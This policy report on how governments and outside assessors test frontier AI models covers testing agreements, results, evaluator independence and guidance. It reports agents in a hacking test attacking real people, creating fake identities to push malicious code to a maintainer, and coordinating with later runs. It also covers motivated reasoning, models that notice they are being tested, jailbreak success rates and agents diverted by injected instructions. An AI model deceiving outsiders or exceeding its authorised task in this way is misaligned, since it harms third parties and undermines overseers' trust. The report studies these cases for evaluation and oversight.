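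Anthropic's history gives managers some reason to make this calculation. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove adds that the company still relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes conflict with the government more expensive. The department punished Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models, not for refusing to have them tested. Still, the administration showed that it was willing to use its buying power in a dispute with an AI company.

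However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to testing in 2024, long before the export controls, so pressure cannot fully explain their cooperation.

The agreements are voluntary in that no American or British law requires a developer to sign an evaluation agreement, and Executive Order 14409 names no punishment for refusing. But "voluntary" is also misleading, because the US government can seriously harm a developer's business through export controls and purchasing decisions, and it has not published rules on when it will do so. Conner goes further and calls the American system "de facto" licensing. That is a fair description of what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, but there is no public evidence that every new frontier model needs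 approval.

The US government could make participation more voluntary by publishing the framework, promising not to consider participation when awarding contracts, and explaining what would justify an export control. It could still act in an emergency. The British government has a milder version of the same problem. It hopes to use the products of companies whose models AISI tests, but it has no comparable power over firms based mainly in the United States.

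### What each side gains and how it can leave

These agreements give a government early warning. If it learns in July that a model due for release in September can break into water companies' systems, it has two months to help them prepare. It also learns first-hand what the best models can do, instead of relying on developers' claims, and its staff get practice on models that no university can obtain.

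A developer that lets a government test its model gets free help from specialists, including some with secret knowledge whom it could not hire, and can tell customers that the model has been tested by a government. An existing relationship with the testers may also shorten a crisis, as it probably did when CAISI examined Fable 5's new safeguards. But cooperating before the release did not protect Anthropic from the export controls. A developer that expects testing to guarantee a smooth release will be disappointed and may put less effort into the next test.

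Anthropic nevertheless offered the US government more in the settlement. It promised earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power (a "significant compute allocation") for government tests and research. These resources help a public body with a limited budget, but they make its work depend more on the company. Anthropic says binding rules should eventually cover all frontier developers equally. A company that already submits to testing would lose little from such a law and might gain a good deal, because its competitors could no longer save time by refusing tests.

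NIST's announcements of the 2024 and 2026 agreements contain no withdrawal terms. A non-binding memorandum lets either side stop at any time, and joint research agreements usually allow either side to leave after giving notice, often 30 days. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to submit its next model. The government can leave just as easily, by assigning its testers to other work or by deciding that a company's models are no longer important enough to test.

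A company that wants to avoid the bad publicity of leaving an agreement can also reduce its cooperation gradually. It might deliver a model three days before release instead of three weeks, refuse to provide a version without safeguards, or decide that an update is too small to count as a new model. Outsiders would probably not notice, since the agreement would still be in force and the government might still report a completed evaluation. Testing bodies could make this harder by publishing, for each model, how many days they had to test it, which versions they received and whether the developer turned down any request. They could do so without revealing test questions or the model's weaknesses.

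When a developer leaves a testing agreement, the testers still know what they learned, so the developer will normally want their duty of confidentiality to continue. The government also keeps all its other powers. A company that left the American scheme would no longer have to give the NSA its models early, but the Commerce Department could still place those models under export controls the day after their release.

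## What government tests have found and what changed afterwards

Giving testers access to a model improves safety only if they find a weakness and report it to the developer, the developer repairs it, and somebody tests the repair. The developer also has to consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. There is good public evidence of what testers have found. Most of what outsiders know about repairs comes from the companies that made them, and there is very little evidence about release decisions.

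### Repairs to safeguards

In 2025 AISI and CAISI looked for weaknesses in the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details about the safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The companies' own accounts of what happened next are fuller.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

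The speed of the repair suggests that the test led to it, because OpenAI would probably have already fixed such serious flaws if it had known about them. Other researchers might have found the flaws later, so the benefit of the test may have been that OpenAI fixed them sooner.

AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI says it responded by changing its software, retraining its filters or enforcing its rules differently. Anthropic let the two institutes test early versions of the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the institutes found several weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the underlying problem.

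Neither company seems to have published how often the same attacks succeeded before and after its repairs. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a repair removed a weakness or only blocked the version of the attack that the testers used.

OpenAI now repeats attacks from earlier testing periods on its new models to check that old weaknesses have not returned. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and can restrict suspicious users, which should make repeated attempts harder.

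In the clearest case of a government body retesting a repair, CAISI tested the new filter that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June 2026. But only Anthropic has made CAISI's verdict public, and the government could influence the release because it had placed the model under export controls. No developer seems to have announced cancelling or postponing a model because of a voluntary government test.

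### Tests of hacking ability

AISI has published more about what models can do than about how developers respond. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Results from 2026 have superseded the earlier hacking results. AISI now uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself over many steps. The table combines figures from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

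| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a better-defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
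| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes in ten would still occur more than a third of the time. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy is far too large to be due to chance. Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

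AISI built Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defending computer networks. Its designers considered likely attacks and had the network's defences reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find routes its builders did not know about.

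GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But a setup error gave the model a head start, and nobody was defending the network. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get much less help.

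The result is relevant to OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI says a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its rules if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real and critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes it as the company's first model to do so.

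AISI says the Zero Energy result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. The result is evidence for the second route, but success on one simulated network cannot show that a model could break into many real ones. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because the testers probably meant different things by a hardened target.

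OpenAI had already released both models when AISI published its result in December, so the publication confirmed OpenAI's rating but did not prompt it. AISI may, however, have shared earlier findings privately. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience. It is too early to know how many have done so.

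### Chinese models and chemistry questions

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models are mainly useful to governments and companies deciding which models to use. In September 2025 the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's were generally less capable and much easier to misuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

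Because these models are open-weight, DeepSeek could fix the problem in its next model but not in copies that people had already downloaded. A business using the model could add its own filters, so the 94% figure does not describe every product built on it.

The American company Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test published in October 2026, with CAISSI under a research agreement. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and making substances, where the purpose of a request is unclear because the same knowledge could help a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale tried the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the top models about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

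These scores do not measure uplift, because the test involved no human users. A novice may also need a series of correct answers. A model with an independent 67% chance of getting each step right would get all five steps of a procedure right only 14% of the time. However, its mistakes may be concentrated in the hardest steps, and a skilled user could correct some of them.

Most models answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. That is not always a failure, since a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Developers could use this finding to train models to weigh risk against benefit, but none seems to have announced a fix based on DualChem so far.

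### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to complete a hacking exercise by attacking people unconnected to the exercise. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise.

Agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

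In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is hidden in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

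AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so none of them had to escape from a closed system. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the attacks. It had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked, and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not finish without going beyond the exercise.

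Willison's criticism explains why the agents could reach real people, but not why Mythos 5 tried to deceive them. Mythos 5 sometimes did so even with the correct instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in a much smaller share of its runs. The exact difference between the models is uncertain because the runs were not fully independent, since some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

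Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which told Claude it had no internet access although a configuration error had connected it.

AISI has since introduced closer control of internet access, monitoring during tests and checks that the model can solve each task in the intended way. It also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The best-documented change after the incident was to AISI's own procedures, though most of the evidence for it comes from AISI.

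### The explanations published in October

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI tried to find out whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise.

During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

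Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even when given all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually needed only about four to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The model could therefore recognise the problem when asked and still continue the attack. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs. A plain prohibition might therefore have prevented most of the harmful behaviour in July, but not reliably.

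Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it reasoned badly. They could not test that explanation directly because they had no access to Anthropic's training records.

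The researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts at the exercise, which made it more likely to try other routes.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
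| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 generally declined because the attack was wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same motives might have attacked. The figures do not predict how often models would attack in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the exercises to give them an opportunity and a reason to do so.

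### Models that notice they are being tested

Anthropic's newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but much more often in the newer models' runs, which could explain why they attacked less.

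A model that suspects it is in a simulation can cause the opposite error. If it attacks because it believes that nobody will suffer, the test exaggerates how often it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning correctly described the results from its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss such results, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway.

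Testers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but this would help only if any suspicion of being tested appears in the model's output. They could also make their simulations more realistic, although connecting a model to real services brings back the danger AISI faced in July. Records of ordinary use would provide another check, but developers hold most of them and privacy limits what they can share.

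AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that tests of whether a model will misbehave are generally less mature than tests of what it can do. In earlier work, AISI checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to take part. Refusals do little harm in a test, but they give testers less evidence of how the model would behave if it accepted the work.

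### Test design and time

Small changes in a test can alter its result. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven they compared often gave an answer that conflicted with their behaviour. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a conflict in only three. In 153 of its 200 runs in the larger experiment, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its 8% attack rate may be too low. A government that used a score as a legal threshold would have to set such details in advance, or a model could pass or fail because of the test's format.

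Tests also become outdated quickly. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult "for a lot longer". Two models now solve it every time, so AISI can't use success on that network to tell whether the next model is better. It can still compare speed and cost, or add defenders, but it will probably need a harder network to measure a large further advance.

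A short testing period is long enough to run a prepared test but may be too short for testers to explain an unexpected result. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy in hours, but it took almost three months to publish its analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. The American scheme allows the government up to 30 days. Testers who found similar behaviour in the last week could warn the developer, but they would probably not know what caused it or whether a fix had worked.

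Government testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI obtained access afterwards, with the model's cyber filters off and its full written reasoning visible, and included the model in the October study. The results could help Anthropic improve its next model, but they came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5.1.

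## Whether government evaluators are independent

AISI had no power to object when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Government testers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test. They also work for politicians, who control their budgets and may have reasons to withhold a result.

An evaluator is fully independent if four conditions hold. First, the company being tested cannot influence the findings, for instance by threatening to withhold its next model. Second, ministers or the president cannot alter a finding or dismiss someone for reaching it. Third, the evaluator has the money for the tests it considers necessary and can employ people able to run them. Fourth, nobody else can stop it from publishing its results, except for details that would help an attacker. An evaluator can meet one condition without meeting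 the others. For example, an army laboratory might be free from AI companies' influence but still need a general's permission to publish.

| Independence | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the tested company | Weak: developers decide what to share | Weak: developers decide what to share, and some help fund its grants | Stronger: it can demand access and information |
| From ministers or the president | Weak: no statute protects it, and staff report informally to the White House | Weak in law: it is a directorate of a ministry | Partial: it belongs to the Commission, but its powers come from the AI Act |
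| In money and staff | Weak: $10 million a year and no permanent director | Stronger: £240 million over several years | Moderate: more than 125 staff, many of whom do other work |
| In the right to publish | Weak: officials halted its reports in June 2026 | No legal guarantee, but it publishes often | Limited by a duty to protect trade secrets |

All three also belong to organisations that promote the AI industry. The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving the American centre elsewhere for that reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British spending plan that funded AISI also gave its parent department up to £500 million for a unit to support "national AI champions". The AI Office has units that encourage European companies to use AI. A damaging report about a leading company could therefore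 annoy an evaluator's superiors even if the company never complained.

### The capture argument

Economists say that an industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. In AI testing, the argument is that testers depend on companies for access to unreleased models, so they avoid findings that would lead companies to withdraw that access.

Testers need the developer's help to examine a closed model before its release or without its safeguards, but they do not need it for open-weight models.

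Companies largely control access in the United States and Britain, as the release of Mythos 5.1 confirmed. But a developer that refuses access gives up the benefits of testing, and in the United States it may also anger the government. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). A company that values the testing is unlikely to end it over one bad report, though it might also support a friendly tester because it fears a strict regulator. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access, so the argument that evaluators depend on companies for access mostly fails there.

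It is much harder to establish that testers avoid unwelcome findings. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Timidity at the American centre could explain the difference, but so could a smaller staff or a habit of reporting through secret channels. The companies also choose what to include in these documents. In 2025, the American centre did report serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI.

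The best evidence against capture is AISI's October 2026 study of Mythos 5. AISI published unflattering results about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it presumably still wanted early access to their next ones. However, the study concerned an incident in AISI's own test, which the institute could hardly have left unexplained. AISI could more easily leave out an embarrassing result from a routine test that no outsider had heard about.

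Capture could also take milder forms. Testers might choose questions that are unlikely to embarrass a company, describe a weakness gently or delay publication. Outsiders cannot tell which tests an evaluator chose not to run, but they can check whether it treats companies whose cooperation it needs more gently than others. The American centre has published harsh assessments of Chinese models and very little about American ones, as one would expect if it were captured. But an order from the White House would have the same effect, and there is more direct evidence for that explanation.

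### CAISSI and the White House

The centre has had little stable leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that observers partly blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His connection to a company thus seems to have led to his removal, whereas critics of capture usually worry that testers with industry backgrounds will favour their old employers. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since then.

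In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models internally and work with other agencies. The instruction came soon after Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in deciding which models need special attention. Some officials complained that a new group was being told to repeat the centre's work.

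In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

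On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding, but under the October plan some of the centre's leaders would answer to a man who helped stop its publications.

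Supporters of the arrangement reply that an evaluator near the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June 2026 give some support to the claim about prominence. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government placed it under export controls, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Technical staff who work beside those advisers might at least get a hearing, though they might also learn which result the advisers want.

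The promise of more money is less convincing, because Congress decides most of the centre's budget. The administration can help a little, and the centre has received a loan from a federal technology fund, but its funding does not seem to have grown much since the new reporting arrangement began.

Britain's AISI is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. AISI nevertheless publishes detailed and sometimes embarrassing results about leading models, so closeness to a head of government does not have to silence an evaluator. But AISI's freedom depends on ministers' restraint, since no law would prevent them from ordering it to stop. Ministers may find restraint easier because most of the companies AISI criticises are American.

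### What the centre has published since June

NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released since the middle of June, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and in July it worked with AISI on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from Moonshot AI. In September it published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

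The centre has also issued two guidance documents since the halt. One covers preparing for and responding to incidents during training and testing. The other is the draft on measuring uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, after the Associated Press story. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry test it developed with the centre, under its own name.

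None of the assessments NIST lists since June is of an American model. The last full report it lists on an American model seems to be from a joint test with the British institute in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The June order may therefore have confirmed an existing practice more than it created a new one.

The centre's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan told it to test whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained in August that the latest assessments no longer included such findings. This makes it harder to explain the halt only as a way to protect American companies, since a report on Chinese propaganda would not harm them.

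People in both parties support publication. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish again, in a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd argued that the centre's findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Secrecy could be reasonable for some results, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, but it is harder to justify for success rates and broad conclusions, which AISI regularly publishes without giving attackers a method.

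The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the administration's wider testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Budgets and staff

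Congress allocates the American centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the centre's total for 2026 at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. Transformer also reports that AISI has almost six times that amount and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

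The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set British departments' day-to-day budgets for three financial years, from April 2026 to March 2029, and their investment budgets for four. The settlement comes to £80 million (about $107 million) a year over three years, or £60 million (about $80 million) a year over four. The four-year figure fits the Associated Press comparison better. AISI also funds outside research, so the gap in money for testing is smaller than the gap between the totals.

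The length of AISI's funding settlement affects its independence, as does the amount. A minister who disliked a report could still cut AISI's budget, but would have to reopen a published plan. The American centre needs money from Congress every year and has very little to spare. At $250,000 per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, which makes the computing power Anthropic promised for government tests hard to turn down.

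A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, establish it in law, and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million, close to AISI's funding. More money would let the centre hire more staff and test more models, but neither the money nor the law would necessarily give its staff a right to publish their findings.

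### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models' cyber abilities, while federal agencies make the final decision. These centres are non-profit organisations that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on money from AI developers.

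The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Department of War. Time may be the bigger difficulty, since the government has only 30 days to examine a covered model before trusted partners receive it. The plan would also leave the assessors dependent on the government. A research centre may hesitate to contradict the department if it needs its contract renewed, and the centre's findings could remain classified.

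The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) separately proposes a federal clearinghouse for private auditors. It would set standards for auditors, collect fees from companies that chose to join, and assign auditors to those companies. An auditor's next contract would then no longer depend on the company it was examining.

Evidence from pollution audits suggests that this could work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed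 several things together, so it does not show how much assignment alone contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

The clearinghouse would have two weaknesses that Gujarat's compulsory audits did not. A company that expected a bad result could decline to join, and Congress would have to create the body and protect it from political pressure. The federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission. The federation therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight, but a president who controlled the overseers could still influence which auditors they approved.

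### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let private assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners that regulators place in banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

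OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work. Each assessor has to stay within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

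Anthropic's terms seem to give METR more freedom to follow an unexpected lead, while OpenAI's bring in a wider range of expertise. OpenAI's right to remove confidential information could matter a lot, because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential. Delays in publication could matter just as much. If an assessor found a serious flaw a week before a release and agreed to wait a month to publish it, customers would use the model for three weeks before hearing about it. Both companies could make their terms easier to judge by letting assessors say publicly when a redaction removed something important to a conclusion.

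This kind of access could reveal things that government testers rarely see, such as how a company trained a model or what its staff said about a warning. It also costs the government little. But comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds, and the companies let it in voluntarily. Assessors who spend a long time inside a company can also grow sympathetic to its staff, which is one reason American bank regulators rotate their examiners.

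The capture argument therefore applies to private assessors too, perhaps more strongly, because they have no export controls or government contracts to use as leverage. METR has some protection because it works inside both companies. If one ended the arrangement after a harsh report, METR could continue at the other, and outsiders would probably notice its departure.

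## Guidance on design and testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Embedded assessors can examine only a few companies. Thousands of other organisations build or buy AI systems that government testers will never examine. The American and British governments try to influence these organisations mainly by publishing guidance.

Guidance carries no penalty of its own. A technical standard is usually voluntary too, but a recognised standards body adopts it once its members agree on the text, and it is normally precise enough for an auditor to check whether a product conforms. A pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct. A rule binds organisations whether or not they accept it. A hospital could follow NIST's advice on testing a chatbot, buy it from a company that has pledged to test its models and is certified under an international standard, and still break a medical privacy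 rule.

### How voluntary advice gains force

A government can make its recommendations binding on suppliers by writing them into contracts. NIST's SP 800-171 lists security practices for organisations that hold sensitive government information on their own computers. NIST cannot make anyone follow them, but American defence contracts require many suppliers to do so. In 2025 Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle the government's claim that it had not met the cybersecurity terms of its defence contracts. That dispute did not concern AI, but Congress has since told the Department of War to develop a security framework for AI suppliers and write it into contracts.

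A state legislature can reward companies for following federal guidance. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI intending, for example, to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct. The company has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with the latest version of NIST's profile on generative AI, or with another recognised framework. NIST could therefore strengthen or weaken a defence under Texas law by rewriting its profile. Colorado's legislature included a similar defence in its AI Act of 2024, but postponed the law in 2025, before any company could use the defence.

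Courts may also consider guidance in negligence cases, although no reported judgment seems to have depended on NIST's AI guidance so far. An American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), suggests that following common industry practice is not always enough to avoid liability. The court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios. A company that ignored well-known advice on testing could have difficulty defending itself by showing that its competitors ignored it too.

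Insurers can make following guidance cheaper than ignoring it. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of protection against cyberattacks. Small organisations that certify all their systems receive some cyber insurance with the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is similarly trying to link insurance for AI agents to its own standard, which draws partly on NIST's work. Insurers have a financial reason to find out which precautions prevent losses, but AI agents are so new that insurers have few past claims to learn from.

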